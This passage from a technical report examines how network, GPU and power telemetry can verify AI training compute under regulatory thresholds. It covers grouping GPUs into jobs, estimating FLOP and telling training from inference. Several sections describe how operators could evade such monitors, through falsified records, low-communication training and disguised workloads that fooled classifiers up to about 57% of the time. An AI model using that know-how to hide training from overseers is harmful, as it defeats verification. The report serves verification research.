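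GPU readings can fill part of this gap because they include traffic between GPUs in the same server. In a 16-GPU job at Princeton, one GPU's readings showed that it was continuously sending data over the network but none to its neighbours. Switch records alone could not have shown the lack of traffic inside the server.

Monitors can also measure storage traffic. In Konishi and colleagues' cluster, each server has eight ports for the GPU network and separate ones for storage. A training job on 32 servers in this cluster could write several terabytes of saved model state every hour. A monitor on the storage network could record that traffic even if all the GPU exchanges stayed inside one pod. nacicankaya expects storage and boundary monitoring to become more important as copper-connected groups grow.

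### How often to measure

A training job sends traffic in bursts much shorter than the usual interval between readings. Khashab and colleagues report that a transfer of a few to tens of megabytes takes around 100 microseconds on an 800 Gb/s link. In the example job, 2.2 gigabytes of gradients would pass through a port in 22 milliseconds. With a step every three seconds, close to the 2.95 seconds that Khashab and colleagues measured in one training test, the port would carry gradients less than 1% of the time.

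Reading the port's counter once a minute would give an average of about 6 Gb/s, with no sign that the link had repeatedly run at full speed. The minute's total of 44 gigabytes would still be right, because a counter adds up everything since the last reading. A monitor that sampled the momentary rate once a minute for an hour would probably not catch a single burst. Hourly totals are therefore a more reliable measure of the size of a job's traffic than a series of momentary rates.

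Operators' usual sampling intervals are too long to show the bursts. Studies of Microsoft's Philly cluster and the Helios clusters read the GPUs every 100 seconds, and a study at Alibaba read them every 15 seconds. Konishi and colleagues note that their 60-second readings smooth out bursts of less than a second.

Sheinberg and colleagues compared readings taken every ten seconds, every second and every 100 milliseconds. The slower readings missed the rapid swings and deep dips in GPU activity. The 16-GPU job filled its network link for about two seconds at a time, roughly every seven seconds for 12 hours. Readings every 100 milliseconds were enough to show this because four GPUs shared a slow 100 Gb/s link. A Rubin GPU has 32 times more network capacity than each of those GPUs had and could send the same data in about 60 milliseconds, so readings every 100 milliseconds would be too infrequent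 to show the burst clearly.

Faster measurement is possible. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) describes microsecond-level monitoring at the network card, and Khashab and colleagues take readings from cards and switches every 100 microseconds to 10 milliseconds. They used these readings to trace a drop in training speed to a background program that was interrupting the job. At the shortest interval, one reading per port for the example job's 1,024 GPUs would produce about 885 billion readings a day, so that interval suits a short investigation better than permanent monitoring.

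Detailed traffic measurements can show how a job is organised. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) measured the training of a 145-billion-parameter model and found that traffic switched on and off in a regular pattern. Each step contained two blocks of communication for every small portion of data fed through the model. An hourly total hides that pattern and merges jobs that ran one after another on the same machines. About a quarter of the Princeton jobs lasted less than ten minutes, but merging matters little for a training run that lasts weeks.

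Averages over long periods are also useful for comparing parts of a network. Using one-hour averages, Jiang and colleagues found a group of switches carrying gradient traffic at 30 to 60 Gb/s instead of the normal 100 to 180 Gb/s, so their engineers looked for congestion.

### What traffic records give away

The privacy objection to usage records applies to flow records too. Training platforms conceal details such as how customers split their models across GPUs, but Jiang and colleagues built a system that infers the splitting method from flow records.

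Traffic at the boundary can also reveal what users are doing. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues tested this in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (September 2026). They sent 60 prompts in six categories, such as summarising, writing code and solving maths problems, to each of ten language models over encrypted connections, repeating each prompt 100 times. For each of the 60,000 exchanges, they recorded only the time, size and direction of every packet, then trained a classifier to recognise patterns in this data.

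The classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, against 10% for guessing. It identified the category of prompt with 76.7% accuracy, against 17% for guessing. Its accuracy was 67.4% in a harder test that used only the models' responses and included only prompts it had not seen in training. The researchers also recorded 2,838 runs in which teams of two to five AI agents worked on ten kinds of task. They identified the kind of task with up to 90.7% accuracy. Using traffic from one agent alone, they reached 66.5% or 78%, depending on how the team was organised.

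The conditions favoured the observer, who had labelled examples of every candidate model and could tell where each exchange began and ended. The models were small, at roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters, and ran on the researchers' own server. A commercial service carrying many users' conversations at once would be a harder target. Doubling the candidate models to 20 only reduced accuracy to 92.2%, but in a separate test, rewording the prompts cut accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%.

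How much an observer can learn from traffic depends heavily on the detail recorded. Features describing bursts of packets were enough on their own to identify the model 94.2% of the time, compared with 30.2% for features describing only the volume and direction of traffic. A flow record is closer to the second kind because it contains the size and duration of a transfer but not the timing of each packet. Volume still predicted the category of a user's prompt 37.1% of the time.

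A monitor can therefore reduce the loss of privacy by routinely keeping hourly totals and collecting packet-level data only for short checks. Those totals also measure a job's traffic more reliably, so the restriction matters little when the monitor is measuring size. It matters more when the monitor has to tell training from inference, because the timing of bursts is useful evidence. Mirroring at the boundary needs particular care because, as nacicankaya notes, providers often remove users' encryption before the traffic reaches the data centre, so copies of whole packets could contain readable prompts and answers.

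### What each measuring point can answer

The table assumes that the operator keeps honest records, but the operator could alter any of them. An outside inspector who suspected this would need tamper-resistant network taps, which are devices on the cables that copy or fingerprint passing traffic.

| Measuring point | Which machines does a job occupy? | How much computation could it have done? | Is it training or inference? | Does it span several sites? |
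|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler and billing records | Yes, if the operator runs the scheduler; otherwise only the customer's rental | An upper bound | Only if the customer declares it | Only if the same operator runs the sites |
| GPU readings | Not on their own | The closest estimate, if they measure the share of the chip in use | Often | No |
| Network-card counters | Show which servers are exchanging data, but not with whom | No | Some evidence, if readings are frequent enough | No |
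| Switch counters | Show which links are busy, with all jobs combined | No | Little, unless one job has the link to itself | No |
| Flow records and packet mirroring | Yes, for exchanges that cross the monitored switches | Only indirectly, through the number of machines | Some evidence, from the pattern of exchanges | Yes, with records from each site |
| Boundary links | No | No | Some evidence, since serving users needs steady outside traffic | Yes, if the sites exchange data over those links |

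## Working out which machines belong to one job

When a customer runs their own scheduler on 128 rented servers, the provider has to infer whether the servers are running one job or 16. Flow records are the natural starting point, because GPUs that exchange a lot of data usually belong to the same job.

Jiang and colleagues at Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong built LLMPrism on this idea. The system monitors a platform where many customers train models at the same time, and identifies their jobs without access to their code or their schedulers' logs. It needs the flow records and an inventory of which GPU is in which server.

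### From flow records to jobs

LLMPrism begins by putting any two GPUs that exchange data into the same group. If GPU 1 sends data to GPU 2, and GPU 2 sends data to GPU 3, all three go into one group, even if GPUs 1 and 3 never communicate.

In a network wired in rails, this splits most jobs into several pieces. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) explains why. When the first GPU in one server has data for the second GPU in another, the communication library usually passes the data over NVLink to the second GPU in the sender's server, which sends it across the network on its own rail. The switches therefore carry eight separate sets of traffic, one per rail, and no flow record links one set to another.

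LLMPrism treats groups that occupy the same set of servers as one job. This works well when jobs fill whole servers, as large training jobs normally do.

The next step is to find out how the job divides its work. LLMPrism labels each pair of GPUs by the sizes of the transfers between them. One repeated size indicates a pipeline link, and several sizes indicate a gradient link. Some labels are wrong, but the regular layout of a job makes it possible to correct them. If GPU A exchanges gradients with B, and B with C, all three belong to the same gradient group, so a pipeline label on the link between A and C must be a mistake.

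LLMPrism uses the gradient bursts to find where each training step ends. The time between one burst and the next is the step time.

### The method on six servers

Suppose a cluster has six servers, A to F, with four GPUs each. A1 is the first GPU in server A, and GPUs in the same position in each server share a rail. One training job runs on servers A to D. A and B form a pipeline, each holding half of a model, and C and D hold a second copy split the same way. A different job runs on E and F, with one copy of a smaller model in each server.

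The monitor has none of this information. Its flow records show five pairs of first GPUs exchanging data: A1–B1, C1–D1, A1–C1, B1–D1 and E1–F1. The second, third and fourth GPUs are paired in the same way, so there are 20 pairs in all.

On the first rail, the pair A1–B1 forms a group of two, and C1–D1 forms another. A1–C1 joins these into one group of four. B1–D1 adds nothing because both GPUs are already in that group, and E1–F1 forms a separate group. After the monitor repeats this on the other rails, it has eight groups.

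| Groups of GPUs that exchange data | Servers they occupy | Result of merging |
|---|---|---|
| A1 B1 C1 D1; A2 B2 C2 D2; A3 B3 C3 D3; A4 B4 C4 D4 | A, B, C, D | One job on 16 GPUs |
| E1 F1; E2 F2; E3 F3; E4 F4 | E, F | One job on 8 GPUs |

The monitor then classifies the links by transfer size. A1 and B1 repeatedly exchange 134 megabytes, as do C1 and D1, so these are pipeline links. A1 and C1 exchange a burst in pieces of perhaps 900, 700 and 600 megabytes, as do B1 and D1, so these links carry gradients. The larger job therefore has two copies of the model, each with two pipeline stages. The smaller job has only gradient links, so it has two copies and no pipeline across servers. If the larger job's gradient bursts end three, six and nine seconds into the recording, each of its steps takes three seconds.

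In the 1,024-GPU job, grouping the GPUs that exchange data gives eight groups of 128, one for each rail. All eight groups occupy the same 128 servers, so the monitor treats them as one job. If the customer were instead running 16 jobs of 64 GPUs, the monitor would find 128 groups of eight GPUs on 16 separate sets of eight servers, and would treat them as 16 jobs.

The monitor can do this with incomplete records. According to *MonkeyTree* (2026), a system for reducing congestion in shared clusters, each GPU in a training job sends most of its traffic to only one other GPU. This fits a common way of combining gradients, in which GPUs pass data around a ring. With a ring in each column of the example's grid, each rail has 128 gradient links and 112 pipeline links. As few as 127 well-placed links can connect a rail's 128 GPUs, and the records would have to miss at least three links before even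 one GPU was cut off from the others.

Sampled records are also good enough, because a single sampled packet proves that a link exists. If each training step takes three seconds, a switch that samples one packet in 10,000 would capture more than a thousand packets from each gradient link in a minute.

### What the tests showed

Jiang and colleagues ran LLMPrism on one minute of records from 2,880 GPUs and found 19 jobs. On five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, it identified the kinds of parallelism with 100% accuracy, compared with 96% before the clean-up step. The timelines it reconstructed were off by less than 0.3%, or about nine milliseconds in a three-second step.

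These results show that traffic alone can be enough to recover the layout of a large training job, but the test conditions were favourable. The tests covered only internal training jobs on one company's platform, and nobody was trying to hide them. A customer could defeat a method that looks for data exchanges by arranging work so that its parts exchange little data directly.

The method will probably work on other companies' ordinary training jobs, because each kind of parallelism uses fixed groups of GPUs that do not change from one step to the next. *ACOS* (2026), a design for networks built from optical switches, relies on this. It also holds for mixture-of-experts models trained with the widely used programs Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed. Recording more traffic would therefore add few new links to a job that is already running. The step that labels traffic is less likely to carry over, because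 LLMPrism sorts links into pipeline and gradient traffic, and exchanges between experts in different servers are neither.

### How merging goes wrong

Merging groups that share servers fails when two jobs run on the same servers. Suppose one customer in the small cluster uses the first two GPUs in each of servers E and F, while another uses the last two. The flow records would show the same four pairs as before, so the monitor would report one job on eight GPUs.

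It is not rare for unrelated jobs to share a server. On Alibaba Cloud, customers run their training programs in containers, which are isolated software packages that can share a server with other customers' containers. Liu and colleagues report that 83% of the containers use eight network cards, which normally means eight GPUs. The other 17% use fewer, so they could share a server. If a monitor mistakes two jobs for one, it could sometimes catch the error by comparing step times, since unrelated jobs would seldom take exactly the same time per step. It could also use account records to separate different customers' jobs.

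Shared storage causes the opposite mistake by linking jobs that run on separate servers. If both jobs in the small cluster save their progress to the same storage server, the first merging step puts all 24 GPUs in one group. The simplest remedy is to use only records from the network between GPUs. Many AI clusters have a dedicated network for GPU traffic, and *FlowPulse* (Krebs, Gavrilenko and colleagues, 2025) describes such networks as having reached hundreds of thousands of machines. Where storage shares the GPU network, the monitor has to recognise and ignore the storage servers.

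A recording that is too long can join jobs that ran one after another on overlapping sets of servers. About half the containers in Liu and colleagues' data lasted less than an hour, so a day of records could chain dozens of unrelated jobs together. A recording that is too short can miss links that are used only at certain points in a step. A minute covers 20 steps of three seconds, but only two of the roughly 30-second steps that Liu and colleagues report as typical on their platform.

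Jobs also take time to start. On Alibaba's platform, most need a couple of minutes to set up all their containers, and the largest can take up to ten. A monitor that recorded only the first minute could mistake part of a job for the whole. An unusual total would be one warning sign. Customers there tend to request round numbers of GPUs, such as 128, 512 or 1,024, and usually a multiple of eight, so a group of 1,016 GPUs probably means the monitor has missed a server.

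### Systems that start with more information

Other recent tools recover the layout of a job in different ways, but the operator usually tells them which machines are in it.

SkeletonHunter, Alibaba's system for finding network faults quickly, monitors a training cloud with more than 40,000 GPUs and about 2,000 jobs running at once. It sends small test messages between network cards, and it has to identify which cards exchange data so that it can test only those links. It gets each job's list of machines from the software that starts the containers, but it has to infer from traffic how the customer has split the model.

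SkeletonHunter measures how much traffic passes through each network card every second, without using flow records or any other information about the other end of the transfer. Cards that hold the same position in different copies of a model send bursts at the same times, because each copy does the same calculations on different data. SkeletonHunter works out the frequencies at which each card's traffic rises and falls, and groups cards with similar patterns. It favours groups of equal size, requires that the size divide evenly into the total number of cards, and never puts two cards from the same server in one group. For the 1,024-GPU job, the correct result would be 64 groups of 16 cards, one group for each position in the pipeline. The system then works out the order of the pipeline stages from which cards send their bursts first.

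Over six months SkeletonHunter found 4,816 network faults. Of the faults it reported, 98.2% were real, and it caught 99.3% of those the team knew about, including faults that users had reported. These figures suggest that it seldom makes serious mistakes in grouping the cards, though they don't measure this directly. With 2,048 cards, it tested about 2,600 links in each round, whereas testing every pair would have meant about 60,000. If it had often left out links that a job was using, it would probably have missed more faults.

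Liu and colleagues warn that the grouping may fail when a customer starts machines only to debug a program or splits a model in a new way. For a monitor, the larger limitation is that the method needs the job list first. Two separate jobs that run the same program on the same number of GPUs could produce similar bursts, and the traffic counts would not show that they exchange no data with each other. The method could still help separate two jobs that LLMPrism had wrongly merged, if their rhythms differed.

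A third approach puts the monitoring inside the training software. *MEGATRACE* (Jiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records every call a job makes to NCCL, NVIDIA's library for exchanging data between GPUs. The system also reads the job's settings, including the model's architecture and how the job divides it, so it does not need to infer the layout. The system slowed training by only 0.16% and has processed tens of thousands of runs on two production clusters.

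This is the best choice for a company diagnosing its own jobs, but it suits an overseer poorly because the customer may control the software. Alibaba's engineers ruled out changing the networking software in customers' containers because of privacy, security and stability concerns.

### Why inference is harder to group

Merging by traffic suits training because a training job has stable, exclusive links. An inference service may have too few links or too many.

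If each copy of a model fits in one server, LLMPrism's method would not find a job. If each copy needs eight servers, the monitor would report 16 jobs on the 128 servers that the operator would see as one service. Counting each copy separately is more useful if a rule limits the size of a single connected system, and counting them together is more useful if it limits the total capacity that serves a model.

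When a service splits prefill from decode, the links between its machines keep changing. *NetKV* (2026), a scheduler for these services, chooses a group of decode machines for each request based on distance, congestion and how much of the request's cache each group already holds. In one example, a prompt of about 33,000 tokens produces some 10 gigabytes of cache. The scheduler sends the request to a group in another pod because that group already holds most of the cache, which cuts the transfer time from 2 seconds to 0.4 seconds.

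As a result, any prefill group may at some point send data to any decode group. If a service has eight of each and pairs them at random, a few dozen requests would probably link all 16 groups, and a busy service handles that many in seconds. The merging step would then treat the whole service as one job. That gives the right total size but hides that the service consists of many interchangeable parts.

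Shared caches could make unrelated services look like one job. *ARK* (2026) describes stores that keep cache in pooled memory, so that different machines, and even different serving programs, can reuse it. If two models' servers read from the same store, the records would link them. Leaving out the storage network would not always help, because some of these stores sit on the fast network that the GPUs use. *SmartGen* (2026) reports that in Mooncake, the system behind Moonshot AI's chatbot Kimi, the prefill and decode clusters keep cache in a pool of ordinary server memory and transfer it over the same kind of direct memory-to-memory network that carries training traffic. A monitor could ignore the store's machines, but it might then lose the only link between a service's prefill and decode clusters.

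Tools for monitoring inference in production start from machines that the operator already knows about, so they do not solve this problem. *LatencyPrism* (2026) describes a system that ran on a cluster of thousands of chips for more than six months and traced slow responses from inside the servers. *StriaTrace*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues, describes a tool from Alibaba with a similar purpose. Both are evidence that detailed monitoring of inference is practical at scale, but neither tool was built to use network traffic to work out which machines form a service.

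### Following a job over time

Because a legal threshold depends on what a job does over weeks, one minute of records is not enough. The monitor has to repeat the grouping at intervals and decide which groups from different times are the same job.

Hardware failures make it difficult to tell which machines belong to one job. *Why Distributed Training Fails at Scale*, by the cloud company CoreWeave, cites research from Meta that puts the average time between failures at 7.9 hours on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs and 1.8 hours on one of 16,384. At that rate, a 1,024-GPU job would stop about 90 times in 30 days, and a monitor that treated each restart as a new job would report about 90 small jobs instead of one large one. If the GPUs were H100s running at 40% utilisation, each small job would perform about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, which is enough to need approval under the draft treaty but nearly a hundred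 times below the level it would ban.

The restarted job may not return to exactly the same servers either. When SkeletonHunter finds a fault, it blocks the affected servers or network cards from new work until engineers fix them. *MonkeyTree* proposes also moving healthy jobs to relieve congestion, and argues that a few well-chosen moves are enough.

A monitor can usually link a resumed job to the one that stopped, because the two look alike. They have the same customer, the same number of GPUs, the same grid of copies and stages, nearly the same step time, and most of the same servers. The match is weaker if the developer changes the job between runs, for example by adding GPUs or starting a new round of training with different settings. The monitor would then need the developer's records to tell whether the work continued on the same model.

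### What the recovered placement reveals

Once the jobs are identified, a monitor can determine how many GPUs each one uses and where they are. It can also determine how many copies of the model are in training, how many stages each copy has, how long a step takes, and when the job started, paused and stopped. The start time may be uncertain by several minutes because the containers do not all start together, but this makes almost no difference over a month.

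The traffic can also give a rough idea of the model's size. In the example, each GPU holds 2.2 gigabytes of gradients. Jiao and colleagues describe a common exchange at the end of a step that combines the gradients in one stage and distributes the results in another. With 16 copies, each GPU sends fifteen-sixteenths of its 2.2 gigabytes in each stage, or about 4.1 gigabytes in total. A monitor that measured 4.1 gigabytes could work back to the 2.2 gigabytes of gradients. At two bytes per number, each GPU would hold about 1.1 billion parameters, and the 64 GPUs of one pipeline would hold about 70 billion.

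This estimate depends on assumptions that the monitor cannot check from the records. If the developer sends gradients as four-byte numbers, the same traffic fits a model of 35 billion parameters. The monitor must also assume that the eight GPUs in each server hold different parts of the model, because the traffic between them never reaches a switch. An estimate within about a factor of two could still expose a developer who claimed to be training a model a hundred times smaller.

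Placement does not reveal whose model it is. An account name shows who is paying, but the customer may be training a model for someone else, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends assuming that apparently separate customers may be working together. Placement also does not show what data the model is trained on or what it is for. A chatbot and a model of protein sequences trained with the same software could produce the same grid and the same step time, even though the revoked US order set the threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than its general one.

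### Estimating the computation

The monitor can now estimate how much computation the job has done:

FLOP = number of GPUs × running time × peak speed of each GPU × utilisation

The traffic gives the number of GPUs and the running time. The operator's inventory gives the type of GPU, which determines its peak speed. Flow records do not show utilisation, so the monitor has to assume a value or take it from GPU readings.

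At 40% utilisation, 1,024 H100s running for 30 days (2.59 million seconds) would do about 1.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a tenth of the EU threshold, and even at full speed the GPUs would do only 2.6 × 10²⁴, so no plausible error would put the total over the threshold. But the estimate is only 5% above the level at which the draft treaty bans a training run, so which side of that level it falls on depends on the assumed utilisation.

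Published figures vary too much to settle the matter. CoreWeave quotes an industry baseline for large training runs that starts at 35%. Jiao and colleagues describe a run on 4,096 GPUs in which a software fault that slowed one GPU cut the run's speed from 404 to 330 trillion FLOP a second, evidently counted per GPU. They do not name the type of GPU, but on H100s those speeds would be 41% and 33% of peak speed. The table applies each figure to the same 30-day job.

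| Assumed speed of each H100 | Share of peak | FLOP in 30 days | Above the draft treaty's ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 trillion a second | 100% | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| 404 trillion | 41% | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Yes, barely |
| 396 trillion | 40% | 1.05 × 10²⁴ | Yes, barely |
| 347 trillion | 35% | 0.92 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 330 trillion | 33% | 0.88 × 10²⁴ | No |

Traffic records can narrow the range somewhat. A fault that slows the whole job lengthens its steps, so if the step time jumps by a fifth, a monitor can reduce its estimate for that period. The records also show how long the job was stopped. If each of the 90 interruptions stopped the job for half an hour, an assumed figure, the job would lose about 6% of its running time, and the estimate at 40% utilisation would fall to just under 10²⁴.

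The number format is a larger source of uncertainty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that Inflection AI trained a large model with 8-bit numbers, which could double the total under a rule that counts every operation equally. The monitor cannot determine the format from flow records, so it would have to ask the developer or check the software.

A regulator could use this calculation to check a developer's own figure. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) set out a hardware-based method for estimating training compute, which PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes as tracking GPU use. The guidelines also let a developer calculate the number of operations from the model's architecture. If a developer's figure implied that its GPUs had run at 5% of peak for a month, or at 120%, the regulator would know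 that the developer had miscounted or left something out.

When an estimate is near a threshold, a monitor should report a range and ask for GPU readings if the range includes the threshold. It also needs to know what the GPUs were doing, because the formula would give the same 10²⁴ FLOP if they had spent the month answering users' questions, and that computation would not count towards a training threshold.

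## Telling training from inference

After identifying which GPUs a job used and for how long, a monitor still has to determine whether they were training a model or answering users' questions. Traffic between groups of machines and readings from the GPUs both distinguish ordinary training from ordinary inference well, but they are less reliable for the mixed work that AI developers also run. Even a small error rate is a problem when few of the monitored GPUs are training.

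### The traffic gap

Copies of a model in training have to combine their gradients at every step, while copies that serve users have no reason to exchange data. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one set of gradients is 1.34 terabytes. Each group of machines that holds a copy of the model has to send that much and receive the same amount at every step. If a step takes about ten seconds, that is roughly 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes a second in total.

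During inference, the same machines only need to receive prompts and send answers. A GPU serving this model handles at most 10,000 tokens a second, and each token is about two bytes, so a group of 72 GPUs needs about 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes a second. By this estimate, training needs almost 200,000 times as much traffic.

An earlier calculation in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gave a wider gap, mainly because it assumed that each GPU handles about 30 times fewer tokens. nacicankaya's estimate for 256 H100s, 0.77 Gb/s (96 MB/s), gives a narrower gap because it includes the formatting around each token. The table compares this figure with the training traffic of the same 671-billion-parameter model.

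| Source of the inference figure | Model and group size | Training traffic | Inference traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 405 billion parameters, 128 GPUs | 131 GB/s each way | 85 KB/s | 1.5 million to 1 |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 671 billion parameters, 72 GPUs | 270 GB/s, both ways combined | 1.4 MB/s | 190,000 to 1 |
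| nacicankaya | 671 billion parameters, 256 GPUs | 270 GB/s, both ways combined | 96 MB/s | 2,800 to 1 |

Ordinary training sends thousands of times more data than inference, even counting the formatting added to inference tokens. That formatting mostly affects traffic crossing the site's boundary, because an operator can add it there and send bare tokens between servers.

Some training methods produce traffic closer to that of inference. In pipeline parallelism, groups pass along intermediate results for each token instead of gradients. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts this traffic at 1,000 or more times that of the tokens. It also considers low-communication training that cuts both the size and the frequency of exchanges a hundredfold, which would leave about 13 MB/s for each group of 128 GPUs, still 150 times the paper's figure for inference. But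 nacicankaya's formatted tokens would take 48 MB/s for the same number of GPUs, so an honest inference service could send more data across the boundary than this kind of training job.

### Where the monitor draws the line

The gap is in the traffic between groups that each hold a whole copy of a model. Inside a group, inference can be as busy as training. An eight-GPU server reading long prompts with MiniMax-M2.5 sent 60 Gb/s (7.5 GB/s) of cache, while a server in the example training job sends about 11 GB/s of gradients on average. A monitor that measured only traffic volume, one server at a time, could easily mistake one for the other.

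The amount of cache also depends on users' prompts. *Prefill-as-a-Service* measured about 5 Gb/s from the same model and server when prompts were 1,000 tokens long instead of 32,000. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* reports that, in a typical hour, moving the cache for one Alibaba application took about 10% longer than computing it.

The monitor can avoid much of this confusion by setting its boundary around the whole service, so that the prefill and decode machines are both inside it. This is harder when a service spans two sites. A prefill cluster of 512 GPUs running Ring-2.5-1T, a trillion-parameter model designed to store less per token, would need about 170 Gb/s of bandwidth to decode machines at another site. That is more than 200 times nacicankaya's estimate for the outside traffic of 256 GPUs, so a limit based on tokens alone would flag a legitimate service.

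The direction, timing and size of transfers help to distinguish training from inference. In inference, cache flows one way, from prefill to decode, whereas in training, groups that combine gradients send and receive similar amounts. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* found that each block of communication in training lasts about the same time from one step to the next. Cache transfers instead follow the arrival of requests. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes training traffic as medium to large flows and inference traffic as small to medium messages, with a few megabytes in each exchange between the experts of a mixture-of-experts model.

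### A test on four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also checked the gap on real machines, using two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100 GPUs, and a single 100 Gb/s Ethernet link between them. A small program on each server read the network counters every 15 seconds. For most comparisons, they averaged the readings over five minutes.

The ordinary training runs used two models, an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and a small mixture-of-experts model from the Mixtral family. Both servers worked on the same model and exchanged parameters and gradients in every step. For inference, one server at a time answered text requests with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, generated images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, or generated five-second videos.

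| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, both models | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| Low-communication training of the Llama model | None most of the time, with spikes of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s |
| Text inference | About 10 KB/s on average |
| Image generation | Peaks near 700 KB/s |
| Video generation | Less than for images, with longer pauses |
| Loading a model before inference | Briefly above 1 MB/s |

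Measured network traffic was more than 100,000 times higher for training than for text inference, close to the ratio calculated for DeepSeek-R1. Sarbakysh and Moskvin set one alert for traffic that stayed above 1 MB/s and another for traffic totalling more than 2 GB in an hour. Both ordinary training runs far exceeded these limits.

Low-communication training was the harder test. Two servers each trained alone for 500 steps between exchanges of corrections, which cut total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. The run still triggered the alert because its spikes were at least 150 times the limit. It would probably have exceeded the hourly limit too, since one set of corrections for an eight-billion-parameter model is 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, eight times the hourly allowance. A hundredfold cut in traffic is too small to hide a job when the gap is a hundred-thousandfold, though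 later methods may cut much more.

Two kinds of legitimate workload came close to the limits or exceeded them. Loading a model is the clearer case, since a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. A monitor could allow occasional large transfers or check their direction, because model weights flow only into the machines that will serve the model. Image generation stayed below 1 MB/s at one request every two seconds, but doubling the request rate would trigger the alert if traffic grows in proportion. An image service that stayed at the 700 KB/s peak for an hour would send 2.5 GB, which would also exceed the hourly limit.

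The test was too small to show how the method would work in a commercial data centre. Each inference model fitted on one server, so the link between the two servers never carried the cache or intermediate results that a larger service would send. The GPUs inside each server communicated about 20 times more slowly than they would in a typical training cluster. The servers had no other customers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose the limits largely by looking at graphs of these workloads, and three inference services are too few to estimate how often a monitor would raise false alarms. The monitoring program ran on the operator's machines, so the operator could easily falsify its output.

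### Readings from the GPUs

A monitor can't use traffic between servers to classify a job that fits inside one server, but it can use readings from the GPUs. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs report without slowing down, each recorded once a second: how busy the chip is, how busy its memory is, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the GPU's connection to the rest of the server. None of these readings contains the model, its training data or its code.

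The data came from 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre chip one generation older than Rubin. Training accounted for 867 runs and inference for 352. The other 185 were workloads such as physics simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Rahman and Tajdari had disguised 421 of the training runs as something else.

They used these runs to build a classifier from 400 decision trees, each of which votes on what the GPU is doing. For each 30-second stretch, the classifier first uses every reading to decide whether the GPU is doing AI work at all. If so, it then chooses between training and inference using only how the readings rise and fall, not their absolute levels. This stops it from learning, for example, that high power always means training, which may hold for only some types of GPU.

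A single snapshot would not have been enough to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 set-ups on an H100 that involved no training, and in 101 of them (35%) the balance between arithmetic and memory traffic fell within the range typical of training. When a small language model was reading prompts, the balance matched that of training almost exactly.

Training and inference look different over time because a training step has more parts. In training, the GPU computes the model's output in a forward pass, then computes the gradients in a backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. It then updates the parameters. Inference needs only forward passes, so training uses about three times as much energy per token.

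On runs it had not seen, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training. Five-second stretches worked almost as well as 30-second ones. Rahman and Tajdari also left out one type of GPU at a time and tested the classifier on the missing type. Its accuracy on undisguised work never fell below 99.4%. An inspector could therefore build a classifier on a varied set of chips and use it at a site with a newer chip.

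The classifier was worse at detecting unfamiliar disguises. In five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier after each round. Once trained on examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. When they withheld a family from the training data, detection of that family averaged 92.2%. Detection fell to 87% and 43% for two families that they had designed with access to the classifier's inner workings, and one much simpler disguise escaped about 40% of the time.

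Disguised training on several GPUs at once was easier to catch. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of it, even when the method was new to it. This is encouraging because large training runs always use many GPUs, but the largest test used eight, all in one server. Rahman and Tajdari did not test jobs that span servers, chips from other makers, or inference services that handle many users at once. The lack of tests on such services matters most for false alarms, because they would make up most of the work at a commercial inference site. The results also assume that nobody has tampered with the readings.

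### Power draw, inside and outside the chip

Power readings alone may be enough to tell training from inference. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, takes a different approach from Rahman and Tajdari's. It builds a checker only from recordings of language-model training, then measures how far any new recording is from that pattern. In tests on a single GPU, a checker built from Llama training runs recognised the training of Qwen, another family of language models. Recordings of inference were further from the pattern, as were those of training ResNet-50, an image-recognition model.

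With this design, the monitor does not need to collect examples of everything else a GPU might do, but it looks for only one kind of training. BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words, fell near the boundary, and a rule that counted image-model training would need another pattern.

All these readings pass through software that the operator may control. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that software by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one H200 GPU. The probe took ten million readings a second, and each recording lasted five seconds. They made 930 recordings of ordinary work, using 25 non-AI workloads and 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters.

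The classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on language models that were not in its training data. Always guessing the most common category would have scored 55%. The update at the end of each training step was especially distinctive because memory speed limits it, which makes the GPU's power draw drop briefly. Most of the useful signal changed slowly, so readings taken about 250 times less often still gave about 95% accuracy, and a cheaper probe might be enough.

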